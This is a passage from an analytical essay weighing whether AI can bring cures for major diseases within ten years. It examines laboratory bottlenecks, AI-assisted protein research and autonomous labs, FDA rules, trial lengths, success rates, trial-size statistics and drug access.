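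AI companies could have given the same reply, that drug development is slow, at any point in the past ten years, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Bender's group also remarks, in the passage that Primack and Rychlewski quote, that many proponents of AI had promised much shorter timelines, and slow development is a weak excuse for a company that promised speed.

A more specific objection is that better AI will improve the results only if it improves the part of the work that causes most failures. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks most of the visible progress has been in making molecules. In Shaywitz's summary, she complains that the field is getting good at making them, but often for the wrong biological targets.

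Koller's figures suggest that drug companies have become less willing to try new targets. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in ten years, yet far fewer new targets were entering the pipeline each year. If AI mainly adds more drugs against popular targets, it will produce some better medicines but leave most untreatable diseases without a treatment.

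Today's models might be much better at choosing drug targets than the models Verge used, because they can read the whole literature and search genetic records far better than older systems could. Nobody can yet show that this leads to better results in patients. The first good evidence would be a run of Phase 2 successes for drugs aimed at targets that AI picked recently.

At the usual pace, a drug has to be in human trials by mid-2030 to meet Amodei's deadline. Most Phase 2 results for targets that AI chooses this year will arrive after that date, so companies would have to start human trials of the next generation of AI-designed drugs before finding out whether the present generation works.

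## Laboratory work, regulators and supply

Rod Wong, the physician who replied to Amodei's prediction on X, jokingly asked someone to send Amodei a Gantt chart of drug development, which would show which steps must wait for others and which can overlap. His post, which Marcus reproduces, lists some steps that nobody may skip: mouse experiments, manufacturing, dealings with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and clinical work.

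People can shorten some of these steps by using AI to take over labour or by buying equipment, and Congress or the FDA can change a rule. But cells and animals grow at much the same speed however much anyone spends. The table gives rough figures for an ordinary drug.

| Step | Usual length | What mostly sets it | Can it overlap with human trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 3 to 5 years | Labour, money and the growth of cells | No |
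| First animal safety tests | About 1 year | Law and the animals themselves | No |
| FDA check before Phase 1 | 30 days | Law | No |
| Longer animal safety tests | 6 months to 2 years | Law and the animals themselves | Yes |
| Shelf-life tests | 12 months or more | Chemistry and law | Yes |
| Building a factory | 3 to 5 years | Money and labour | Yes, at the company's risk |
| FDA review | 10 to 12 months | Law and labour | Mostly no |
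| Reaching patients | Open-ended | Money and organisation | No |

George Yancopoulos of Regeneron does not expect AI to appear by some miracle and tell researchers what to do, or to cut drug development from 15 years to five, 东方财富网 reports. He is right about the timeline unless trials get shorter, because the three phases of human trials alone usually take five and a half to seven years. But the other steps take about as long, so speeding them up could still save years.

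### Where laboratory time goes

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis expects AI to save four years overall. His company already uses AI at every stage of its research and finds that it saves the most time before human trials, according to 赵. Finding a candidate takes Novartis four years on average, and AI can remove up to two of them, so at least half of the overall saving would have to come from later steps.

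Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for cells and animals to grow. In good conditions the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while most human cells that grow well in a dish divide about once a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, which is ten hours for the bacterium and a month for the human cells. Neurons grown from a patient's stem cells take weeks or months to mature. Mice bred to develop Alzheimer's-like clumps in the brain are often not useful until they are six months old.

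A laboratory with more money can keep more of these mice, but it can't make them reach six months of age any sooner. AI's best chance of saving time here is to reduce the number of rounds of experiments. If a project normally needs five two-month rounds, a model that designs the experiments well enough to need only two rounds would save six months.

Laboratories also lose a lot of time for reasons unrelated to growth. Anthropic's biology team gave an example on 4 November, six days before Amodei's video, in *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026). Vaults are large hollow shells of protein found in most human cells. Two American scientists discovered them in 1986, and nobody yet knows what they do. The team wanted to find out whether similar proteins from bacteria, and from viruses that infect bacteria, would also form shells.

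Claude searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein, and the team chose 44 to make. According to WATTBA's *Anthropic bepaalt met AI voor het eerst de vorm van een raadselachtig* (2026), they tested these in tubes without living cells, then put the best 24 into *E. coli*. Fifteen stayed dissolved instead of clumping, and seven of those formed particles that looked like vaults. *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, the team's own paper by Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues, reports that eight did. An electron microscope confirmed the shape of four.

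Separating vaults from the rest of a cell usually takes about three days. The team instead tried a column of porous beads. Small molecules enter the pores and move through the column more slowly, so the much larger vaults come out first. Claude helped choose the equipment and suggested loading the contents of the broken cells without purifying them first. The scientists worried that this would clog an expensive column, but it worked, according to Antipov (2026), in *Claude вскрыл молекулярную загадку возрастом 40 лет. Но внутри обнаружилась новая тайна*. Going from cells to a sample ready for the microscope took about 90 minutes.

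The three days were evidently not biologically necessary. Scientists were using a method that worked and had a sensible reason not to risk the column. Other laboratories probably have many slow habits like this one, and an AI that knows the literature on every kind of equipment is well placed to find them. The improvement also matters more when a laboratory repeats the step often. Purifying 30 proteins one after another would take 90 days by the old method and 45 hours by the new one.

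凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026) reports that Claude's faulty plan for growing the cells delayed the project by two weeks, long enough for nearly five purifications by the old method. Claude also skipped a standard step when it first processed the microscope images, and produced a flawed map of the protein that the human scientists had to correct. Under their guidance, Claude later built the first complete model of a vault in 34 hours and finished the final map in about a week. Anthropic estimates that this usually takes several weeks.

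The project took less than four months. That seems fast, though Anthropic did not run the same project without Claude for comparison. The conditions were also close to ideal, because *E. coli* grows overnight and the work needed no human cells, animals or patients. The researchers have not shown that the shells form in the bacteria and viruses the proteins came from, and they still don't know what vaults do.

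### Robots that run experiments all night

People did the physical work on the vaults, but OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to a laboratory of robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) justifies the experiment on the grounds that progress in much of biology depends on how quickly scientists can try something, learn from it and try again.

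The task was to make a protein cheaply without living cells. Scientists break cells open, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, fuel and salts. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots combined them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with very little human help, according to R&D World.

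The cost of the protein fell by 40% to $422 a gram, which implies a previous best of about $700. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27% rise in the amount of protein per litre of mixture. These results improve a method that many laboratories use, and GPT-5 achieved them by experiment rather than by finding them in a book.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* nonetheless calls the limitations significant. The lab worked with a standard test protein that glows green, so a machine could measure success by brightness within hours, but a drug meant to slow memory loss gives off no such signal.

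Robots could, however, help a great deal with the missing data that Ricks and Law complain about. Switching off every gene in every type of human cell would take 8 million experiments. At Ginkgo's pace of 72,000 a year, one laboratory would need 111 years to run them, so 111 laboratories could finish in a year. Experiments on living cells are slower and harder than mixing liquids, so the work would really take longer, but a rich company or a government could still pay for enough laboratories to collect this data. Testing every pair of genes, however, would take 80 billion experiments, enough to keep all 111 laboratories busy for 10,000 years even at Ginkgo's pace.

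Setting up such a laboratory is also slow, because instruments from different manufacturers rarely work together and specialists have to write software to connect them. In August Anthropic previewed a common standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other devices. *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) puts set-up time at weeks or months without the standard and hours or minutes with it. Office work in laboratories is shrinking as well. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two chemical analyses by a contract laboratory. Claude returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity results matched the laboratory's.

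### Animal tests and the law

Before a company may give a new drug to volunteers in the United States, it has to show the FDA how it makes the drug, what it knows about the drug's safety, mostly from animal tests, and how it plans to protect the volunteers. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin.

Drugs that people will take for longer generally need longer animal tests. If volunteers will take a drug for three months, researchers normally have to give it to animals for at least three months first. A medicine for long-term use needs about six months of tests in rats and nine in dogs or monkeys. It often also needs a study of whether it causes cancer, which lasts two years, most of a rat's life. Companies run the longest studies during human trials, so the studies rarely delay approval.

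Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in December 2022 and allowed companies to submit other evidence, such as tests on human cells or computer models. Little changed at first, because companies preferred to send the FDA the animal data it was used to. In April 2025 the agency said it wanted animal studies to become the exception within three to five years. It started with antibodies, a class of drugs for which tests in monkeys can be unreliable. In a 2006 trial at a London hospital, an antibody called TGN1412 that had seemed safe in monkeys put six healthy volunteers into intensive care within hours.

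In December 2025 the FDA followed this with draft guidance that companies could shorten or drop the six-month monkey studies for many antibodies. The change will spare many monkeys and save a lot of money. It will save less time than it seems to, because companies usually ran those studies alongside human trials. The first human trial would start sooner only if the FDA let companies shorten the tests that come before it.

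Researchers in Philadelphia have shown how quickly a new treatment can reach a patient in an emergency. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half of the babies who have it. Doctors and scientists designed a CRISPR treatment for his mutation, tested it in mice and monkeys, and had it manufactured. The FDA took a week to agree to its use. KJ received the first dose when he was about six months old, and he improved and went home.

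The team took about half a year to complete every step on Wong's list except a conventional trial. Supporters of Amodei's prediction can fairly cite this as proof that the usual delays are not inevitable. But the doctors knew exactly which single letter of DNA to correct, the boy might well have died without treatment, and several companies donated work. Nobody knows what causes most cases of Alzheimer's disease with similar precision, and regulators will not accept the same risks for a pill that millions of healthy 60-year-olds would take to prevent it.

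### Faster review and fewer trials

After the trials, the FDA usually takes 10 to 12 months to review the evidence, or about eight for drugs it gives priority. In June 2025 it announced a voucher for drugs that serve what it calls national priorities, aiming to finish their reviews in one or two months. The first approval under the scheme, that December, went to an old antibiotic that a company had agreed to make in the United States.

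A two-month review would save about ten months. A drug could then enter its first human trial between autumn 2029 and spring 2031, instead of between late 2028 and mid-2030, and still win approval by Amodei's deadline. However, the FDA has given vouchers to only a small share of drugs, and reviewing every drug that quickly would take many more reviewers or very good software. But in spring 2025 the government cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it said it would spare drug reviewers.

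The FDA has also reduced the number of trials it asks for. Since 1962 American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the agency long took this to mean two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus supporting evidence, and it has often done so for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial would be the normal requirement for all drugs.

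The second trial guards against a lucky result. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two separate trials. The FDA can partly replace the second trial by asking for stronger results or other evidence, such as a known effect on the cause of the disease. Dropping the second trial will save companies a lot of money, but many drugs will reach patients no sooner because companies often run both trials at the same time.

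If AI took two years off discovery, better methods halved the first year of animal tests, and every drug got a two-month review, development would be a little over three years shorter. That is close to the four years Narasimhan expects AI to save within a decade. Getting from choosing a target to approval would still take roughly seven to eleven years.

### Evidence that might persuade regulators

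Narasimhan concedes that regulators could go further if researchers convinced them that a model's predictions were reliable. The FDA outlined what it would want to see in draft guidance from January 2025. It told companies to state exactly which question a model is answering, and to provide more evidence when a decision depends more on the model or when a mistake would be more serious. A model that helps to choose a dose for closely watched volunteers would therefore need much less evidence than one that replaces a Phase 3 trial.

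Safety testing is the most likely place to start. In 2022 scientists at the company Emulate reported testing 27 drugs, whose effects on patients were already known, on a liver chip. The chip is a small device that keeps human liver cells in conditions like those in the body. It detected 87% of the drugs that damage the liver, although many of the harmful drugs had passed animal tests, and it did not wrongly flag any of the others. The FDA has since accepted the chip into a programme for evaluating new methods.

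Twenty-seven drugs are far too few to justify skipping a trial. If a model predicted that 100 new drugs were safe and none caused serious harm, the true share of harmful drugs among those it predicts to be safe could still be as high as 3%, by a standard statistical rule. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 correct predictions with no errors. Checking each prediction would also require a human trial, so regulators could relax the rules only after several more years of trials under the existing ones.

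The FDA could shorten this wait by using its own records. It holds confidential results on thousands of failed drugs, including many results that companies never published. Those results are unlikely to be in an AI model's training data, so the agency could give a model the laboratory data on each drug, have it predict what happened in patients, and score the predictions within weeks. If a model did very well, Narasimhan's condition might be met much sooner than he expects. Today's models would probably do badly, because they are still poor at predicting what happens to cells in a dish.

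Narasimhan is probably right that companies will still need human trials to prove a drug's benefits, as opposed to its safety. Companies would have to convince regulators to trust a model separately for each disease, and for Alzheimer's the model would have very few successful drugs to learn from.

### Making enough of a new drug

Companies can do much of the manufacturing work during the trials. For example, they have to show that the drug remains stable in storage, and regulators normally want at least 12 months of results from three batches. Storing the drug at higher temperatures gives an early idea of its shelf life, but companies still have to store some at the normal temperature and wait.

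A large plant for making antibodies or other proteins can take three to five years to build and cost more than a billion dollars. During the Covid pandemic, governments paid companies to prepare for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so doses were ready on the day of approval. Doing this routinely is expensive because most drug candidates fail. A company that built a plant for each candidate at the start of Phase 1 would end up using only about one in ten.

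Most companies wait for good results before they build factories, so they can run short of a drug once it succeeds. The FDA listed tirzepatide, the diabetes and obesity drug from Ricks's company, Eli Lilly, as in shortage from December 2022 until late 2024. Lilly was one of the richest drug companies in the world and lost money on every unfilled prescription, yet it needed two years to catch up with demand. AI may help companies design factories and run them better, but people will still have to build them.

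### Why hepatitis C is still common

Hepatitis C shows what can happen after the science succeeds. The virus slowly scars the liver and can cause liver failure or cancer, often after decades without symptoms. Since 2014 doctors have been able to cure it with tablets alone. A course lasts 8 to 12 weeks, has few side effects and cures more than 95% of patients who complete it.

Yet the World Health Organization estimates that 50 million people had the virus in 2022, about a million caught it that year and about 240,000 died of it. Only about a third of those infected had been diagnosed. By the end of 2022 around 12.5 million people had taken the new drugs, an average of about 1.4 million a year, so treatment was only slightly outpacing new infections.

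Price was the first obstacle. The American company Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course of its first tablet, and many insurers would pay only for patients whose livers were already badly damaged. Prices have since fallen, and some poorer countries can buy a course for about $60. But most people with the virus feel well and don't know they have it. There is no vaccine, and many of those at highest risk inject drugs, rarely see a doctor and can catch the virus again after being cured.

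The problem also persists in the United States, despite its wealth. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, only about a third of Americans with a hepatitis C diagnosis on record between 2013 and 2022 had cleared the virus. Nearly 70,000 people in the country still catch it each year.

Egypt did far better with much less money. It once had one of the highest infection rates in the world, about one adult in ten, largely because health workers had reused needles in an earlier campaign against a parasitic worm. The government negotiated low prices, had local companies make the tablets, and from late 2018 tested about 50 million people in seven months. More than 4 million Egyptians have had treatment, and fewer than 1% of the population now carry the virus. A determined government can therefore bring a disease close to Amodei's standard within a few years of having a cheap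 cure.

Cancer and Alzheimer's don't spread through needles as hepatitis C does, so cures for Amodei's four diseases would have one advantage over the hepatitis tablets. But most would probably be harder to deliver. Nearly everyone with hepatitis C can take the same tablets at home. The CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease costs $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy and weeks in hospital, so very few people received it in its first two years on sale. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was less confident that AI could overcome inequality than that it could invent new technology.

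Heart disease is an even more discouraging comparison, because some of the drugs that prevent it are old and cost pennies a day. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.4 billion adults had high blood pressure in 2024 and only just over one in five had it under control.

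## How long trials in people take

Most of Amodei's critics think human trials alone will take up his ten years. Ricks called randomised proof in humans "the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest. In the posts that Marcus collected, Rich Law estimates that clinical trials take five to eight years, and Nicolas Kirchuk says a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote on 4 December that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, and argued that Amodei's timetable is impossible because no algorithm can skip this step.

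A drug that is almost ready for its first volunteer could still complete seven years of trials within the ten-year timetable. The objection about trial length applies mainly to drugs that nobody has found yet.

### Seven years or ten?

Most published figures are higher than seven years. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them, puts the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an IQVIA executive gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so development took over a year longer in 2025 than in 2024, while drug companies were taking up AI. The increase is weak evidence against AI, because a drug that finished in 2025 after ten years had entered trials in about 2015.

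Nuijten and van Gelder (2026), in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, cite an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval between 2011 and 2020: 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for regulatory review. They also cite a more recent study with a median of 8.3 years and a mean of 9.1, which is higher because a few drugs take much longer than the rest. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* gives a median of 7.3 years in that field, but the antibiotic oritavancin took more than 18, partly because its manufacturing process had to change several times.

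Cancer drugs reach approval somewhat faster than average. *Breast cancer drugs* reports a median of 7.8 years from the application to start trials until US approval for breast cancer drugs, and 6.9 years for other cancer drugs.

These figures differ partly because researchers measure between different start and end points. A drug that moves through the phases without a break can finish in six and a half to eight years, but many companies pause between phases, and IQVIA includes those pauses. The table works back from Amodei's deadline.

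| Drugs | Typical time from first trial to approval | Latest start for approval by 10 November 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2011 to 2020 (Nuijten and van Gelder) | 10.5 years | May 2026 |
| All drugs, 2025 (IQVIA) | 10 years | November 2026 |
| New drugs, recent median (Nuijten and van Gelder) | 8.3 years | July 2028 |
| A typical drug (MIT Technology Review) | 7 years, plus about 1 for review | November 2028 |
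| Breast cancer drugs | 7.8 years | January 2029 |
| Other cancer drugs | 6.9 years | December 2029 |

By IQVIA's figure, a typical drug first given to a volunteer this week would miss the deadline by about a month. Half of all drugs are faster than the median, so these dates aren't hard limits. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* finds a median of 4.2 years from the start of Phase 3 to approval, although it covers only nine companies. At that pace, a drug would have to start Phase 3 by about August 2032 to meet the deadline.

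Narasimhan is hopeful that drug development will become faster than these past figures. Novartis wants to cut the average time from the start of research to approval from 12 years to 8 over the next ten years, according to 自由時報. A project that began today would win approval in December 2038 if it took 12 years, two years after Amodei's deadline, or in December 2034 if it took eight, two years before it.

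Whether the project meets the deadline therefore depends on how soon the improvement comes. Suppose the average falls steadily from 12 years to 8 over the decade, and every stage speeds up in proportion. An average successful project that began today would then take about 9.9 years and win approval in late October 2036, roughly two weeks before the deadline, which would leave no time to treat patients. No forecast is accurate to two weeks, but Narasimhan, whose figures these are, evidently expects a good deal of acceleration, even though the press quotes him as a sceptic. He told the *Financial Times* that the truth about AI probably lies between the AI companies' high hopes and the drug industry's doubts, as 赵 reports.

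### Most candidates fail

A project that starts today will probably fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) examined 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 and put the chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval at 6.7%. The figure from the same database in 2014 was 10.4%.

Other estimates are higher. Narasimhan starts from 8%, and *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) gives around 12%, which Narasimhan hopes to reach in ten years. The figures differ partly because Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that fails against four cancers and succeeds against a fifth counts as one success in five.

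The decline is partly good news, because companies now look for signs of benefit in Phase 1 and drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. This is largely why fewer than 40% of programmes now pass that phase, compared with over 75% in 2006–08. Chancellor also suggests that companies developed the easier drugs first and now take on harder diseases. Still, the rate that Narasimhan wants to raise by half has fallen by more than a third in about ten years.

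Some evidence suggests that AI could help. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies' AI-enabled programmes with similar programmes that did not use AI. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than the other programmes, but they did no better in Phase 2. The older figures for AI-designed drugs show the same pattern. Roland warns that the sample is fairly small, and success rates for the industry as a whole did not change.

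Low success rates matter less if companies test many drugs. If each candidate has a chance *p* of approval, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company would need about 28 candidates for a 90% chance of at least one approval if the success rate is 8%, or about 18 if it is 12%. Chancellor gives separate rates for the fields that cover Amodei's four diseases.

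| Field | Success rate from Phase 1 | Candidates needed for a 90% chance of one approval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 8.8% | About 25 |
| Heart and circulation | 6.0% | About 37 |
| Neurology, including Alzheimer's | 5.3% | About 42 |
| Cancer | 4.7% | About 48 |

Companies can test that many drugs. Well over a hundred drugs for Alzheimer's disease are already in trials, so regulators will probably approve at least one more by 2036. But approval means only that a drug worked better than the comparison treatment, perhaps only slightly. The calculation also assumes that each drug's chance of success is independent of the others, but many of them target the same few proteins. If 42 drugs all depend on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they will all fail.

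AI companies are now trying to predict trial failures by simulating patients. Beasley reports that in July the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted no significant benefit. The real trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. The start-up had given Reuters six forecasts in advance, and five were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

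Good simulations would spare patients from useless trials and save a lot of money. They would not shorten the trials of a drug that works unless regulators accepted simulated patients in place of real ones. The models can improve only with data from real people. Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that such data come mostly from trials, so AI will learn no faster than the trials run.

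### Recruiting patients and waiting for results

Recruiting patients takes up much of a trial. A company has to find hospitals willing to take part, and the hospitals have to find patients who have the right form of the disease, take no conflicting medicines and accept that they may get a placebo. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the average time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. Follow-up starts when each patient joins, so if enrolment takes 16 months and every patient needs 18 months of follow-up, the last visit comes 34 months after the first patient joined.

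Companies lose more time between trials, while they analyse the results, decide whether to continue and find money for the next phase. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. None of this waiting comes from biology, and AI can already search medical records for suitable patients, help choose hospitals and draft the documents for the next trial, so it may well save a year or more.

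AI can do much less to shorten follow-up, especially in a trial that tries to prevent Alzheimer's disease. In 2014 researchers began to test solanezumab, an antibody made by Eli Lilly, on people aged 65 to 85 whose memories were normal but whose brain scans showed amyloid, the protein that forms clumps in Alzheimer's. They screened more than 6,700 people and needed until the end of 2017 to enrol 1,169. Each volunteer then received infusions of the drug or a placebo for about four and a half years while researchers tested their memory and thinking. The researchers had extended the trial beyond its planned length to give a difference more time to appear. In March 2023, nine years after the start, they announced that solanezumab had not slowed the decline.

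If a company began the same trial today, it would have the result in about January 2036. A quick review could then bring approval just before Amodei's deadline, if the drug had already passed Phases 1 and 2. Faster recruitment might save two or three years, but it would still take years for healthy participants to decline.

Trials can be slow even when researchers predict their results well. One example is osteoporosis, in which bones become thin and break easily. Teslo writes that rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and that drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But because fractures are infrequent, a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain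 in late-stage development.

Investors had an unusually good chance of success but still left, because proving the benefit took too long and cost too much. This is a reason to doubt that better predictions will bring many new medicines.

### Would a much stronger drug need a shorter trial?

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to show that it does more good than harm. He suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this year, in an interview Teslo quotes, that trials of better drugs might take one year.

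Statisticians can calculate how much smaller such trials could be. They use the hazard ratio (HR), which compares how fast an event such as death or a heart attack occurs in two groups. An HR of 0.7 means that, at any given time, patients on the drug are having the event at 70% of the rate in the comparison group. The lower the HR, the stronger the drug. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of events needed is roughly

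4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 sets the usual standard of proof, under which a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, for better or worse. The 1.28 gives a drug of the assumed strength a 90% chance of meeting that standard. The top line comes to about 42, so everything else depends on the HR.

Only patients who have the event add to the count, so the trial must follow enough people for long enough. The last column assumes that 3% of the comparison group has a heart attack each year and that the trial lasts three years.

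| Hazard ratio | Events needed | People needed for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 3,780 | About 44,000 |
| 0.7 | About 330 | About 4,300 |
| 0.5 | About 87 | About 1,300 |
| 0.3 | About 29 | About 500 |

Amodei is right that more effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. A trial of a drug that prevented 70% of heart attacks would need less than an eighth as many patients as a trial of one that prevented 30%. If the company instead kept the larger trial of 4,300 people, it would take about four months to record the 29 heart attacks needed to show that the more effective drug works.

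Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trials, which she thinks depends little on how confident researchers are in the drug. She is right about confidence, since researchers can be certain that a drug works and still need 44,000 patients to prove it if the benefit is small. But Amodei's essay was about strong drugs, not just drugs likely to work, and a drug's strength does affect how long its trials take. Teslo accepts in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, though she doubts that this is a general solution.

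Cancer drugs provide a rough test of whether more effective drugs get through trials faster, because doctors can match some of them to patients whose tumours have a particular mutation, and matched drugs tend to work better. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that these personalised drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, almost three years less than the 93.5 months for the others. Regulators took about six months to review either kind. At the personalised drugs' pace, a drug could enter its first trial as late as mid-2031 and still win approval by Amodei's deadline.

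A few drugs have been much faster. For rare-disease drugs, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives a median of 7.2 years from first trial to marketing application, but adagrasib, for lung cancers with a particular mutation, took only 2.9 years. Imatinib, a leukaemia pill, was first given to a patient in June 1998 and approved in the US in May 2001. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took a high enough dose.

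So trials of an exceptionally strong cancer drug could realistically take about three years, and such a drug could enter trials as late as the end of 2033 and still meet the ten-year deadline. That gives researchers several more years to find it than the usual pace would. But three years is still three times Amodei's figure of one year, and few drugs work nearly as well as imatinib.

### Quicker measurements

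Imatinib and adagrasib also reached patients quickly because the FDA approved them before knowing whether they made people live longer. It relied on surrogate endpoints, such as blood counts and tumour shrinkage, which doctors can measure within weeks or months. The FDA calls this accelerated approval, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Nuijten and van Gelder estimate that accelerated approval saves about three years.

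Surrogates also influence which drugs companies develop. According to a 2015 analysis by economists, which Teslo cites, the FDA relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, which the economists attributed to their shorter trials.

A drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. *Recent FDA-approved kinase inhibitors for cancer therapy in 2025* reports that later studies of drugs in imatinib's family have sometimes failed to confirm an expected gain in survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* followed the 14 most recent accelerated approvals for these cancers. One had become a full approval, three had been withdrawn, and ten were still awaiting confirmation. One of the withdrawn drugs, infigratinib,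 had been approved because it shrank tumours in 23% of patients. Semaglutide also improved measurements in Alzheimer's trials without helping patients.

AI might find better surrogates by comparing early measurements with what later happened to thousands of patients. Regulators would still want evidence from several long trials that a drug's effect on the measurement predicts its effect on the disease. Researchers took 12 years to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames scattered data, poor funding and an opaque procedure for most of that time, so the next surrogate could take less time. But regulators would have to accept a new surrogate for Alzheimer's prevention within the next few years for it to help a drug meet Amodei's deadline.

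### Why the Covid vaccines were so fast

The Covid vaccines are Amodei's best example of fast clinical development. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Janssen vaccines each took eight months, the shortest times in its data. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months.

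In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with eight who received the vaccine, a hazard ratio of about 0.05. The formula is rough for effects this large, but it suggests that about five cases would have been enough to show that the vaccine worked. The trial had 170, so the vaccine's strength can't be the main reason the trial was fast.

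The pandemic itself did more to speed up the Covid vaccine trials. Almost any healthy adult could volunteer, and Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months. The virus was spreading so fast that by November enough of them had caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. Protection began within about two weeks of the first dose, and people who caught the virus usually had symptoms within days, so the trial didn't need years to show a difference. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments covered much of the financial risk, and regulators read the data as they came in. The FDA still asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. It first authorised the vaccine for emergency use, then gave full approval eight months later.

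Other diseases offer few of these advantages. The formula assumes that a drug works at full strength from the first day, which is nearly true of vaccines but not of most preventive drugs. If 43,000 people joined a trial of a heart drug with an HR of 0.3, the formula would predict a clear result in less than two weeks. But a drug that slows the build-up of fat in the arteries needs months or years to prevent many heart attacks.

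Approving a Covid vaccine in two months would have required a different kind of evidence. BioNTech gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in April 2020, and by June it had measured their antibodies but had no proof that the vaccine protected people. Regulators would have had to accept antibody measurements in place of that proof, or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Some doctors supported such trials at the time, and British researchers did infect volunteers with the virus in 2021. Researchers can't test Alzheimer's drugs this way because they can't give volunteers the disease.

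### What a small trial misses

Rare side effects are a good reason not to make trials as small as the formula allows. In spring 2021, doctors found that Janssen's Covid vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in about four of every million people who received it. About 22,000 people had received it in the main trial, so the trial had only about an 8% chance of including even one case. To have a 95% chance, Janssen would have had to vaccinate about 750,000 people.

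Small trials can miss serious side effects. A trial of 500 people, enough to prove the benefit of a heart drug with a hazard ratio of 0.3, would give the drug to 250 of them. If the drug caused liver failure in one patient in 500, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 250 would have it. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept that risk. Regulators would be far more cautious with a pill to prevent Alzheimer's, because if 20 million healthy people took one with the same risk, 40,000 would suffer liver failure.

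Relapses can also come long after a trial has ended. In the most common kind of breast cancer, about half of relapses occur more than five years after diagnosis. A two-year trial might show that a new drug delays relapse, and a regulator might reasonably approve it, but nobody would know yet whether the patients were cured. To show by November 2036 that patients stay free of the disease for five years, doctors would have to treat them by November 2031.

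In Alzheimer's, amyloid builds up in the brain for 15 to 20 years before memory fails. Even if a drug prevented every case, researchers could prove it only once enough people in the comparison group had become ill. Choosing volunteers who are close to having symptoms makes the trial faster, but by then the drug may be too late to help.

### Vertex's success rate

Leiden's company, Vertex, has improved its success rate in drug trials without relying on faster ones. In his Fortune essay, Leiden puts that rate at over 70%, compared with 10% to 20% for the industry. He also writes that more than 90% of drugs entering clinical development fail, which implies an industry success rate below 10%, so the 10% to 20% figure presumably measures something else.

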